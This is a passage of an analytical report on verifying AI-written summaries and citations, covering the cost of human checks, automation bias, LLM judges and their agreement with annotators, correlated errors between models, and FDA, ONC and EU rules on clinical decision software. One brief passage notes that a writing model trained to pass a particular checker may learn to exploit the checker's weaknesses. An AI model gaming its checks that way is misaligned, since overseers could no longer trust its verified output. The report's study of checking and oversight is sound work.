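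Workload changes both sides of the comparison. When there is a backlog, each minute costs more because other claimants are waiting, and a hurried caseworker misses more errors. Suppose that on a busy day the cost of a check doubles to £3 and detection falls to 50%. The table gives the expected saving minus the cost for each check:

| Share of dates that are wrong | Quiet day | Busy day |
|---|---|---|
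| 10% | +£14.50 | +£7.00 |
| 5% | +£6.50 | +£2.00 |
| 1% | +£0.10 | −£2.00 |
| 0.2% | −£1.18 | −£2.80 |

Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on whose losses the agency counts. If it counts only the £20 it spends on correcting a wrong date and leaves out the claimant's loss, the expected saving at a 5% error rate is 80p, and checking looks wasteful.

A check can also do harm by making someone reject a true claim, as the physicians did when they turned down CORA's correct answers. If f is the chance of this and M is its cost, the condition becomes

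p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × M

If the caseworker wrongly rejects 2% of correct dates, and each wrong rejection costs £100, checking on a quiet day is worth £4.60 instead of £6.50 when 5% of dates are wrong. When 1% are wrong, checking now loses money.

### Why rare errors get through

A caseworker who checks 40 dates a day and detects 80% of the wrong ones will find eight errors a week if 5% of the dates are wrong. If 0.2% are wrong, she will find about one every three weeks. Finding that one error takes 625 checks, which cost £937.50 and save £200. It is hard for even a conscientious caseworker to stay alert for that long when errors are so rare.

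If her attention drops, d drops with it. The share of all claims that are wrong and pass the check is

p × (1 − d)

If a system gets 5% of dates wrong and the caseworker catches 80% of those errors, 1% of all dates are wrong and go unnoticed. Now suppose a better system gets only 2% of dates wrong, but the caseworker checks less carefully and catches only 30% of the errors. The share of dates that are wrong and go unnoticed rises to 1.4%. The better system has led to slightly worse final decisions, and the agency has still paid for the checks.

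Finding no errors can also mislead a reviewer. If 1% of dates are wrong and she detects 80% of the errors, she still has a one in five chance of finding none in 200 checks.

Experiments on automation bias probably underestimate this problem because they include so many errors. Almost a third of the later suggestions in the mammogram study were wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, the AI's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. People who see an error in every other case have more reason to stay alert than people who see one every few weeks. But physicians in an experiment aren't treating real patients, which could make them less careful than they are at work.

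### What links cannot reveal

Checking every link in a summary doesn't reveal what the summary leaves out. For the late claim, the links for the leaving date, application date and deadline could all pass even if the summary didn't mention a letter about the claimant's hospital stay, which might excuse the delay.

Fok and Weld discuss a version of the maze with the same problem. The AI must identify the closest of three exits, and it draws a path to the one it recommends. The person can confirm that the path is valid, but not that it is the shortest. They predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would help. The equivalent for the late claim would be to show the evidence for accepting it next to the evidence for refusing it, though this would still depend on the system finding the hospital letter.

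The only reliable way to find an omission is to read the file, which is the work that the summary was supposed to save. Let T be the time the job takes without AI, r the time it takes to read the AI's output, n the number of claims to check, t the time per check, and q the chance that the person has to do the whole job anyway. The system saves time only if

r + n × t + q × T < T

Suppose a caseworker takes 30 minutes to read a benefit file, and a summary of it takes two minutes to read and has 12 claims. If each check takes a minute and a half, and there is a 10% chance that an error forces her to read the whole file, the expected time is 2 + 18 + 3 = 23 minutes, so she saves seven. If each check takes two minutes, she saves one. If she reads the whole file to look for omissions, she spends 32 minutes, two more than without the summary. She may still want the summary for accuracy, as a check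 on her own reading.

Some evidence suggests that real savings can be this small. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked on written cases. Those with access to a language model took 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 seconds for those without. The 46-second difference could be due to chance, and opening and reading a single guideline might take at least that long. In Du, Paluch and colleagues (2024), *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, a doctor reported that checking GPT-4's responses took more effort than making the diagnosis without it. That is one person's experience with an old model, but the same will happen whenever an expert can produce an answer faster than she can check one.

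### Making checks cheaper

An agency doesn't have to check every claim. It could check the leaving date in every case where that date decides the outcome, and only a random sample of the other claims. The sample would show whether the error rate is rising without using much staff time. However, sampling protects the system as a whole better than it protects any one person, because a claimant whose wrong date was not in the sample doesn't benefit until the agency uses the results to fix the cause.

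Sampling doesn't solve the problem of attention either, since the people who check the sample will also see few errors. A manager could add summaries with known errors to the sample and count how many the staff find, as long as nobody uses those summaries to make real decisions. This would measure d directly and give them a reason to keep looking.

Displaying evidence better can make checking faster and direct attention to what is missing. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tests VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. Its written reasons are meant to be traceable to the patient's chart and to flag unresolved information that could change the decision. Clinicians rated these reasons higher than those of two other systems on five qualities, including traceability and completeness.

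Each comparison used only 16 pairs of patients and trials, but the researchers chose them so that VERDICT and its competitor were right equally often. VERDICT's higher ratings therefore can't simply reflect greater accuracy, as UroBot's might. But they don't show that clinicians make fewer mistakes when they use VERDICT.

For a benefit file, a simple addition would be a list of the documents that the summary doesn't cite. If the summary cites nine of fourteen documents, the caseworker can read the other five first, and the hospital letter would be among them. This wouldn't catch a fact omitted from a document that the summary cites for something else, but it would take much less time than reading the whole file.

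Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems warn readers when a search found only weak evidence, and distinguish a source that proves the answer from one that is merely on the same subject. Both ideas seem promising. Chanda and colleagues also suggest requiring an explicit check before anyone changes an answer, but this seems less promising on its own, because the physicians in their study already had to rate every source and still abandoned correct answers.

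Splitting an answer into smaller claims makes each one easier to judge. It doesn't necessarily reduce the total work, since twelve one-minute checks take as long as four three-minute checks. People save time by skipping the claims that don't matter and by knowing which part is wrong when a check fails. *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of approach in a randomised trial on cancer treatment. As the title indicates, it increased clinicians' trust. That would be an improvement if they had trusted good recommendations too little, but it doesn't show that they became better at spotting bad ones.

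## Checking citations with software

Software can check thousands of links in the time a caseworker needs for one, so an agency could use it to check every link and have staff read only the ones it flags. Some parts of the check are deterministic, meaning a fixed rule gives the same result every time. Other parts depend on a model's output, which can be wrong and can vary from run to run.

### The stages of a check

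| Stage | What the software does | Fixed rule or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Split the answer into claims | Finds where sentences end, then selects the sentences that make a claim | Rule for the sentences, judgement for the claims |
| Confirm that the source exists | Looks up its identifier or requests its web address | Rule |
| Match the quotation | Searches the source for the quoted characters | Rule |
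| Judge support | Compares the claim with the passage | Judgement |
| Check that the source is in force | Compares dates in a register of versions and looks for later sources that change the rule | Rule for the dates, judgement for the rest |

Mistakes in splitting text into claims are easy to overlook because a missed claim never reaches the later stages. In the guideline test by Zhang and colleagues, software removed the citation markers, divided the text into sentences and dropped fragments under 15 characters. A language model then selected the sentences that made a clinical claim. It kept only 345 of the 792 sentences from Claude Haiku 4.5, partly because Haiku often put its evidence inside the markers, so removing them left little in the sentence. Some systems also divide sentences into smaller claims, which can separate a claim from its condition, for example by wrongly shortening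 "If she was in hospital, she may claim late" to "she may claim late".

A fixed rule can settle most questions about whether a source exists. The citation test in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) passes a link if the server returns the standard success code. This catches dead addresses, but not pages whose content has changed. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), comparing text settled 94.1% of the fields in bibliographic entries without a model. An LLM judge handled the rest and tended to flag too many fields. For example, it marked an identifier as false when the identifier belonged to an article's preprint instead of the published version, but a human reviewer recognised the two as versions of the same work.

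To match a quotation, software searches the source for the same characters, usually ignoring differences in formatting. A quotation can use an ellipsis to leave out a "not" that is in the source and still match. Zhang's rule also let a quotation add a "not", because it ignored any piece between ellipses that was shorter than ten characters. This probably had little effect on the results, since the stronger models rarely used ellipses, but a hospital could prevent both errors by rejecting quotations that contain ellipses.

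For legislation, a register can record when each version started and ended. A version applies on date t if

start ≤ t < end

Software can check whether a cited rule was in force once someone has decided which date matters, such as the day the claimant applied. Court decisions have no end date to check, but legal publishers sell citators, such as Shepard's and KeyCite, which list later decisions that cite a case and mark those that overrule or criticise it. A person or a model has to read the later decision to assign that mark, and a decision that undermines the case's rule without citing the case may not be listed.

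### Classifiers and judges

An entailment classifier is a natural language inference program that outputs the probability that a passage establishes a claim. It flags claims that score below a threshold the developer chooses. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, trained one on general, clinical and scientific text. At a threshold of 0.7, it caught 84.2% of all unsupported claims, and 87.5% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. They apparently chose the threshold on the same 200 examples they used to measure these results, so the classifier may do worse on new ones. It also read only the first few hundred words of a passage, so it would miss support that appears later.

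An LLM judge receives written instructions along with the claim and passage, and returns a label. It can follow rules that would be hard to build into a classifier, such as ignoring a condition that the question already states. But its label can change between runs, so Zhang and colleagues used the majority of three labels.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 300 claims from fact-checking organisations, using the same evidence each time. A model with 9 billion parameters gave the right verdict on 186. Running it five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and taking the majority verdict raised this to 196. A model from the same family with 27 billion parameters got only 156 right, mainly because it more often declined to decide.

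When the researchers removed the relevant evidence and left only unrelated passages, the systems still reached a verdict on 7–14% of the claims. The systems may have relied on information from their training, which would be a serious fault in a citation checker. For example, a checker trained on texts that say when aspirin treatment should start could accept a quotation as support for a claim about the timing, even if the quotation doesn't mention it.

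### Measuring agreement with people

To test a judge, researchers ask people to label the same claims and compare the results. Simple agreement can be misleading. If 95% of links are sound, a program that passes every link agrees with a perfect reviewer 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label.

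Two people labelled 70 of Zhang's claims as fully supported, partially supported or neither. One of them agreed with the judge on 64, so p_o was 91.4%. This annotator used the three labels 34, 28 and 8 times, and the judge used them 30, 30 and 10 times, which gives

p_e = (34 × 30 + 28 × 30 + 8 × 10) / 70² = 39.6%

and a kappa of 0.858. The other comparisons follow the same method:

| Raters | Claims | Kappa |
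|---|---|---|
| The two people | 70 | 0.853 |
| Main judge and annotator 1 | 70 | 0.858 |
| Main judge and annotator 2 | 70 | 0.810 |
| Main judge and GPT-5 mini | 7,049 | 0.788 |
| Main judge and Grok 4.3 | 7,049 | 0.647 |

The judge agreed with each annotator about as well as the two annotators agreed with each other. However, both annotators helped write the paper, so although they didn't see the judge's verdicts, they probably shared an understanding of the labels that an outside clinician would lack. The last two rows compare the judge with other models, so they don't directly measure its agreement with people.

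The judge gave the lower grade in all 14 of its disagreements with the annotators. Both annotators accepted all 30 claims it had labelled fully supported. This is reassuring for anyone relying on that label, but a sample this small can't rule out an error rate of nearly 10%. The annotators would have upgraded four or five of the 30 partially supported claims, so by their standard the published rates of full support are probably a little too low.

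Other judges are too lenient. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims and agreed with an LLM judge 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge had passed a claim that the researchers did not consider fully supported. Agreement rose to 75% without one system whose claims were hard to interpret. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 was stricter than one of the annotators, flagging 12 claims that this person had accepted. A benefits agency therefore can't assume that a judge validated on clinical guidelines will be equally strict with employers' letters, and would have to label a sample of its own links to check.

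### When the standard is unclear

Chen and colleagues asked two physicians to check 300 cited claims that GPT-5.5 had judged. The physicians agreed with GPT-5.5 91.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. Most disagreements were over claims that were one medical inference away from the cited passage. The physicians accepted 82% of these claims, while GPT-5.5 accepted 68%.

In one example, the passage described a drug as "not recommended if eGFR < 30". The eGFR estimates kidney function, and lower numbers are worse. The claim was that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needed no dose adjustment. A physician might accept this because 72 is far above the limit. But the passage gives no dose for patients above 30, and a drug's label could forbid it below 30 and also require a lower dose between 30 and 90. The judge's instructions were to reject claims that added facts or conclusions to the passage, so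 rejecting this one would have been reasonable.

The gap between 82% and 68% therefore seems to come partly from the physicians and the judge using different standards for support, a difference that a more capable model wouldn't remove. Someone has to decide what readers may infer for themselves. A strict standard makes sense if a caseworker without medical training will read the claim, but the same flags might waste a kidney specialist's time. A checker could also give claims that need one inference a separate label and state the inference, so that the specialist could accept it quickly and the caseworker would know to ask someone.

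### How many flags are right

Suppose an agency has 1,000 links, of which 100 are bad. A checker catches 90% of the bad links and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad links | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good links | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Half of the 180 flags are false, even though the checker is right about 90% of links of either kind. This happens because there are nine times as many good links to flag by mistake. If p is the share of links that are bad, d the share of bad links the checker catches and f the share of good links it wrongly flags, then

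share of flags that are right = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The same checker looks much better or worse depending on the system it checks:

| Bad links per 1,000 | Flags | Share of flags that are right | Bad links passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 420 | 86% | 40 |
| 100 | 180 | 50% | 10 |
| 10 | 108 | 8% | 1 |

When only 1% of links are bad, a caseworker has to read roughly 12 flagged links to find one real error. She may start dismissing flags without reading the links.

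In the main example, the checker still cuts her reading by 82%, from 1,000 links to 180, and only 1.2% of the links she skips are bad. But she can also miss errors in the links she reads. If she recognises 80% of the bad links she reads, she finds 72 by reading the flagged links and would find 80 by reading all 1,000. The agency therefore misses eight more errors with the checker, unless having fewer links to read makes her more careful.

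Published accuracy figures can hide this dependence on the mix of links. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes legal answers and audits each claim against its citation. Two law-trained annotators labelled 148 claims and agreed well (kappa 0.846). On the 131 claims where they agreed, 80% of the audit's flags were right, and it flagged 87.5% of the claims they questioned. But the audit's labels for the type of error, such as "unsupported" or "miscited", agreed poorly with theirs (kappa 0.275). A lawyer could use the flags to decide what to read but shouldn't trust those labels. The annotators were collaborators on the project, so an outside test would be stronger evidence.

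The sample contained equal numbers of claims with each of the audit's four labels, so the audit had flagged three-quarters of them. The published rates imply that it passed 35 of the 131 claims, and that the annotators found fault with 11 of these. In ordinary use, it would presumably pass a larger share. If it passed 700 of 1,000 claims, and the same proportions of passed and flagged claims were bad, it would catch about 240 bad claims and miss about 220. It would therefore catch 52% of the bad claims, compared with 87.5% in the sample.

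### When the writer and the checker make the same mistakes

A checker that catches 90% of errors in a test may catch fewer of the errors made by a model similar to it. Suppose the model writing the report produces 100 bad links, and 20 come from misreadings that the checker shares. The checker misses all 20 and catches 90% of the other 80, so 28 bad links pass instead of 10. If the agency adds a second checker that shares the same misreadings, about 21 still pass. Only one would pass if the checkers' mistakes were independent of the writing model's and of each other's.

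Models share mistakes. In a comparison of 71 models cited by Pavlíček and colleagues, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one-third by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. The best model for writing and the best model for checking could therefore make similar mistakes.

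A checker from another company may not provide an independent check. Pavlíček and colleagues built a procedure in which models proposed quotations for and against a claim, software confirmed the quotations, and another model audited what each one established. When the procedure reached a verdict, it was right 77–81% of the time. A larger auditor, or one from another model family, did not make these verdicts more accurate or more independent of a single judge's. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of automated judge. Some of that correlation could come from unclear scoring rules or disagreement among the human raters rather than from mistakes by the models.

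Two checkers miss bad links independently if

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses)

An agency can test whether two checkers miss the same errors by having people find bad links in the writer's real output, then counting how many each checker misses and how many both miss. Planted errors are a weaker test because a random wrong date may be easier to spot than a natural misreading. Without such a test, a lawyer who has AI tools review a brief several times may learn little more than from one review.

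A checker should also not see the writer's reasoning or another judge's verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues report earlier findings that a judge shown a score in its instructions gives a score closer to that one, even when told to ignore it. They therefore hid from the auditor whether a quotation had been offered for or against the claim. Qian and colleagues hid the writer's reasoning from their auditor but used the same model to write and to audit, and they acknowledge that it could still favour its own text.

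A writing model rewarded during training for passing a particular checker may learn to exploit that checker's weaknesses. For this reason, Chen and colleagues used their entailment classifier in training and reserved GPT-5.5 for the final evaluation.

Checking claims against a different kind of evidence probably gives more independence than checking them with another language model. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested FAITH, a method that compares medical claims with a knowledge graph, a database of links between diseases, drugs and symptoms. FAITH scores a claim using the shortest path between the two things the claim connects and the meaning of the links on that path. Its scores correlated more closely with clinicians' judgements (0.70) than the other tested methods' scores did.

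FAITH was less reliable at finding specific errors. When clinicians marked the most incorrect claim in an answer, it identified that claim with a precision of 65% and a recall of 59%. It also leaves out claims whose terms are missing from the graph, and it relies on a language model to extract the claims, so it isn't fully independent. Because it tests whether a claim fits established knowledge, it can supplement a citation check but not replace one. A knowledge graph doesn't contain the facts of an individual case, such as the date a claimant left her job.

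### Building the link in from the start

A system can also gather its evidence before it writes the answer. Chen and colleagues' medical agent searches for documents, lists claims with citations, and then gives its answer. This order alone did not make the citations sound. When training rewarded only correct answers, with no penalty for missing or bad citations, the agent still listed its evidence first, but the share of claims without a supporting citation rose from 16.5% to 31.8%.

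Chen and colleagues then changed the reward so that a correct answer earned credit only if every claim had at least one citation that scored above 0.7 on the entailment classifier. The share of unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, while accuracy stayed at about 75%. Physicians who checked a sample found a similar gap between the two versions. When the researchers replaced the retrieved documents with irrelevant ones, accuracy fell by 17 percentage points for the new version and by 5 for the old one, which suggests that the new version relied more on its documents.

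This is promising, but it comes from the developers' own tests of a small model. The reward also required a single passage to support the whole claim, so it would penalise a correct claim about when benefit payments start if the evidence for it was split between a regulation and an employer's letter.

Qian's legal system uses software for a simpler check, confirming that each answer has the required sections in the right order before releasing it. The researchers tested the citations separately, after the answers were final. In 70.8% of the answers, the conclusion was right and every citation led to a passage the system had retrieved, compared with 59.5% for the best alternative using the same model. Part of the improvement may come from different instructions. Neither figure measures whether the passages supported the claims.

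The researchers also had the system rewrite its answer until at least 95% of the claims passed the audit. It rewrote almost every answer, the quality fell, and the 70.8% figure dropped to 48.1%. An auditor that raises many false flags can make a good draft worse, so it seems better to show the flags to a lawyer than to have a model rewrite the text automatically.

When a model summarises a benefit file, software could insert facts such as dates from the record. The model would write "she stopped work on" followed by a reference to a field, and the software would replace the reference with the date from that field. This would prevent the model from miscopying 31 March as 3 March. The date could still be wrong if the model chose the wrong field or someone entered the wrong date, so the caseworker would still need a link to the employer's letter to check it.

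## Medicine: letting the clinician review the basis of a recommendation

In the United States, whether software that recommends a treatment counts as a medical device depends partly on whether the clinician can check the basis of the recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, so developers who want to avoid FDA regulation have a reason to show their sources, although the rule does not require them to cite anything.

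### Where device regulation stops

Congress created the rule in 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Section 520(o)(1)(E) concerns clinical decision support, which is software that helps with choices such as which test to order or which drug to prescribe. Such software is not a device if its developer intends it to meet all four of these criteria:

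1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

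The type of data that software analyses can be enough to make it a medical device. FDA counts a single blood glucose result as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Software that analyses the stream is therefore a device, even if it cites a source for every sentence.

Software that fails the review criterion can still be sold, but it is subject to FDA's device rules, which can require the agency's clearance or approval first. Software that passes may still give bad advice, because passing doesn't mean that FDA has tested its recommendations. In effect, the law lets the clinician's review replace the agency's. However, the health secretary can bring a type of software back under device regulation if it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

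### What FDA wants clinicians to see

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that FDA issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the four criteria. The guidance is not binding and uses "should" for recommendations. A developer may take another approach that satisfies the statute, though FDA may disagree that it does. FDA still listed the guidance as final in September 2026.

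FDA's example of software that passes the review criterion suggests treatments for end-stage kidney disease:

| What the clinician should be able to find out | What the kidney software shows |
|---|---|
| What the software is for, who should use it and for which patients | It lists treatment options for this disease. The decision isn't urgent, and users have the time and training to understand the guidelines. |
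| Which inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be | The diagnosis, laboratory results and demographics in the patient's record, with requirements for data quality |
| How the method works and how well it performed in tests, in plain language | How the developer built and validated the algorithm |
| How the recommendation fits this patient, and what is missing or unknown | How her information matches the guideline's criteria for each option, and whether the record lacks any expected information |
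| Which sources it relies on, such as guidelines with their date or version | The guidelines, which contain enough information about the studies behind their recommendations |

The account of the method should summarise the general approach, such as a panel of experts, a statistical model or AI. It should describe the data well enough for a clinician to judge whether they represent her patients. It should also report the results of validation studies, so that she can see which groups the software has not been tested on and for which groups its performance varies.

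Suppose the software reads the record of a 58-year-old man and lists haemodialysis, peritoneal dialysis and assessment for a transplant as options. (FDA's example doesn't name the options, so these details are invented.) If it showed only this list and a link to the guideline, the kidney specialist would have to work out why each option was listed. Software that followed FDA's recommendations would put the guideline's conditions for a transplant assessment next to the entries in the record that meet them. It would also warn her that an expected heart scan is missing from the record. She might know that another hospital scanned his heart last month, or see that a laboratory result is two years old.

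The example therefore covers the rule, the facts and the application, whereas a citation to the guideline would cover only the rule.

FDA also describes software that doesn't let the clinician adequately review the basis of a recommendation. One program ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies and shows which patient information it used. It is still a device, because the clinician can't get the full reports of the studies and the program doesn't identify the ones that best match the patient. Another program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Although its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, it provides too little information about its inputs, its data and the key variables behind its recommendations for a clinician to tell why it recommended another scan for a particular patient.

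FDA comes close to recommending an evidence link for drug information. It wants software to keep the information up to date and show its source prominently. For example, a program that warns about drug interactions should link directly to a trusted, current source such as DailyMed, an official US collection of drug labels. FDA also warns against information overload and wants the details that matter most to the decision shown first.

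### Urgent decisions

In FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the review criterion because the clinician probably won't have time to review the basis of the recommendation. FDA adds that urgency makes automation bias worse. A program that detects possible sepsis and sounds an alarm is therefore a device, even if the basis for the alarm is well documented.

A program that uses blood pressure, smoking, weight and a blood test to predict a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event can avoid FDA enforcement, but one that uses the same inputs to predict such an event within the next 24 hours can't.

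Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that FDA has still not explained when a decision becomes time-critical. FDA's examples suggest that it reads the term broadly. It treats software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily measurements as time-critical, although a clinician might have days to respond to some predictions. An analysis in National Law Review warns that the time-critical category could cover many health care settings.

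FDA's 2022 guidance discussed this limit on urgency under the criterion about recommendations. In January 2026, FDA moved it to the review criterion. The 6 January version still contained some of the old wording, which FDA removed on 29 January. Covington concludes that the agency's overall approach to urgent decisions hasn't changed. The new placement makes more sense, though, because an urgent recommendation is still a recommendation that the clinician lacks time to check.

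### One recommendation instead of a list

The FDA interprets "recommendations" to mean information and options that inform a clinician's judgement. A specific diagnosis or an instruction to give a specific treatment does not count. This is a problem when only one treatment is suitable, because a software developer might have to add poor options to make a list.

The 2026 guidance deals with this through enforcement discretion. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other requirement, FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules for devices. One example in the guidance is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, describes this as a relaxed reading of the criterion. McDermott Will & Schulte's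 *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) presents the January update as part of a more hands-off approach to digital health.

The statute has not changed, so FDA could withdraw this promise more easily than Congress could repeal an exemption. The condition is also hard to apply, because someone has to establish that only one antibiotic is appropriate, and the clinician may be using the software to find that out. If the software has overlooked an alternative, she sees one well-documented drug and nothing to compare it with. It would help if the software also listed the main alternatives it had ruled out, with the fact in the patient's record that excluded each one.

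### Would a cited chatbot answer qualify?

FDA's guidance includes AI in a list of methods that a developer might describe, but none of its examples is a chatbot or a language model. Covington names AI and consumer tools as subjects FDA left out. Chatbot developers therefore have to work out for themselves how the criteria apply.

When a clinician asks whether her pregnant patient needs low-dose aspirin, the system might reply that guidelines recommend it for patients like this one and link to the current version of a guideline. The link identifies the source and its date. If the system can search only recognised guidelines, its developer can also argue that it relies on what FDA calls well-understood and accepted sources. That argument is harder to make for a system that searches the open web, because it might use a forum post.

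The answer still lacks much of what the kidney software shows. The clinician can't tell from "patients like her" which risk factors the system considered, or that nobody gave it the patient's allergies. The developer could describe the method and test results in the product's documentation, but a chatbot is much harder to validate than a program for one disease because it accepts almost any question. Good results on questions about heart disease would be weak evidence that it answers questions about pregnancy well.

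A deeper problem is that "basis" could mean either the evidence that justifies a recommendation or the information the software actually used to produce it. These are the same for a program that applies a guideline's rules one by one. They can differ for a language model, which can answer from its parameters and then cite a guideline that agrees. FDA objected that the mammogram software did not show the key variables that influenced its recommendations, which suggests that the agency cares about what the software actually used. Asking a chatbot for its key variables wouldn't reliably reveal them, as the test by Bolla and colleagues showed.

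If the FDA required proof of what actually caused a recommendation, few chatbot developers could provide it. If it accepted evidence that justifies the recommendation, a hospital tool could plausibly qualify by answering from dated guidelines, matching them to the patient's record, listing missing information and publishing its test results. An answer with only a link probably wouldn't qualify under either standard.

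The exemption also depends on the intended user. It covers software for health professionals, whereas FDA treats decision support for patients as a device function, although it doesn't enforce the rules against every such product. The same answer about aspirin could therefore come from an exempt product in a clinic and from an app on a patient's phone that counts as a device. For a general-purpose chatbot, it also matters whether the developer intends any medical use.

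### Too strict or too weak

FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) takes the developers' side. It says that the review criterion has always been hard to implement and that the disclosures in the 2022 guidance seemed virtually impossible to make. It adds that developers couldn't tell how to give clinicians enough information without revealing trade secrets.

FDA insists that developers of proprietary software explain the basis for its recommendations, as other developers must. They can usually do so without publishing their code or the model's parameters, because FDA asks for a summary of the general approach, at a level of detail that suits the user. Complexity is a stronger objection than confidentiality, since a plain-language summary of how a developer trained and tested a language model can't explain why the model recommended one drug over another for a particular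 patient.

One could object that the criterion is too weak to protect patients, because it requires only that clinicians be able to review the basis of a recommendation, not that they do so. A developer could meet the criterion by disclosing everything on FDA's list, even if no clinician read it. A clinician who does read the source may still wrongly trust the answer, as some physicians did in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues.

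FDA partly addresses this problem by considering how automated the software is and noting that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis of a recommendation in practice. A test with planted errors would show whether they can, but FDA doesn't specify one.

The exemption also has a practical defence, since clinicians have long used textbooks and guidelines without FDA's approval, and it would be odd to require approval for a program that finds the right page faster. This argument is strong for a program that displays a guideline, but weaker for one that reads a patient's record and applies the guideline to her, because an error in applying it can harm her even when the guideline is right. For that kind of software, evidence that clinicians notice its mistakes would be a better reason for an exemption than a complete set of disclosures.

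### Source attributes in health records

Another American agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), used a more direct rule, which it is now removing. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) describes its certification program for electronic health record software as voluntary, but clinicians and hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare program that affects their payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system, according to survey data in Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

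ONC's HTI-1 rule required certified software to support "source attributes", which are facts about where a decision-support tool comes from and how it works. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from a health technology association, gives the main ones:

- a bibliographic citation, the tool's developer, its funding source, and its release and revision dates
- whether the tool uses data on demographics, social circumstances or health status
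- for predictive tools, details such as the output, the intended use, uses that are out of scope, and the data for training and testing

Users had to be able to see this information in plain language, on the screen or through a link, by the end of 2024. The government hoped the information would help clinicians assess whether algorithms were fair, valid and safe, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

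These attributes describe the tool, not its individual claims. If a record system reminds a doctor to test a diabetic patient's blood sugar, the citation can identify the guideline behind the reminder. But an AI summary tool could display every attribute correctly and still give the wrong date for the patient's last test.

In December 2025, ONC proposed HTI-5, a rule that would remove the requirements. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of evidence that they were clinically useful. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026).

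ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026. It removed 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 ONC had proposed to remove, but kept the proposed cuts to decision support. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that the rule removes the requirements to support source attributes and let users see and change them, along with the risk-management requirements for predictive tools. The requirement for user feedback on evidence-based tools remains. The changes to decision support take effect on 28 December 2026.

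Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians object that they will now have to vet AI tools without standardised disclosures. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, but it isn't clear that new transparency requirements will follow.

ONC's argument about usefulness is plausible for a doctor during a consultation, who has little reason to look up who funded a reminder. It is less convincing for the hospital committee that decides which tools to buy. The committee needs to know which patients the developer tested a tool on, and it needs the same facts from every seller to compare tools. Developers can keep supplying the information voluntarily, and a hospital can demand it in a contract, though a large hospital group will find that easier than a small rural clinic. FDA's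 guidance also gives developers who want to stay outside device regulation a reason to disclose much of the same information.

### European device rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the American review criterion, so showing the clinician a guideline doesn't exempt software from the regulation. As adopted in 2017, it defines a device by the manufacturer's intended medical purpose. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess the manufacturer's compliance before sale. The EU AI Act adds duties for some of these products.

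The same drug-interaction software could need assessment as a medical device in the EU but not in the US. In the 2017 *Snitem* case, decided under earlier legislation, the EU's Court of Justice held that software is a device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses. The FDA lists drug-interaction warnings among the functions that can fall outside its device rules.

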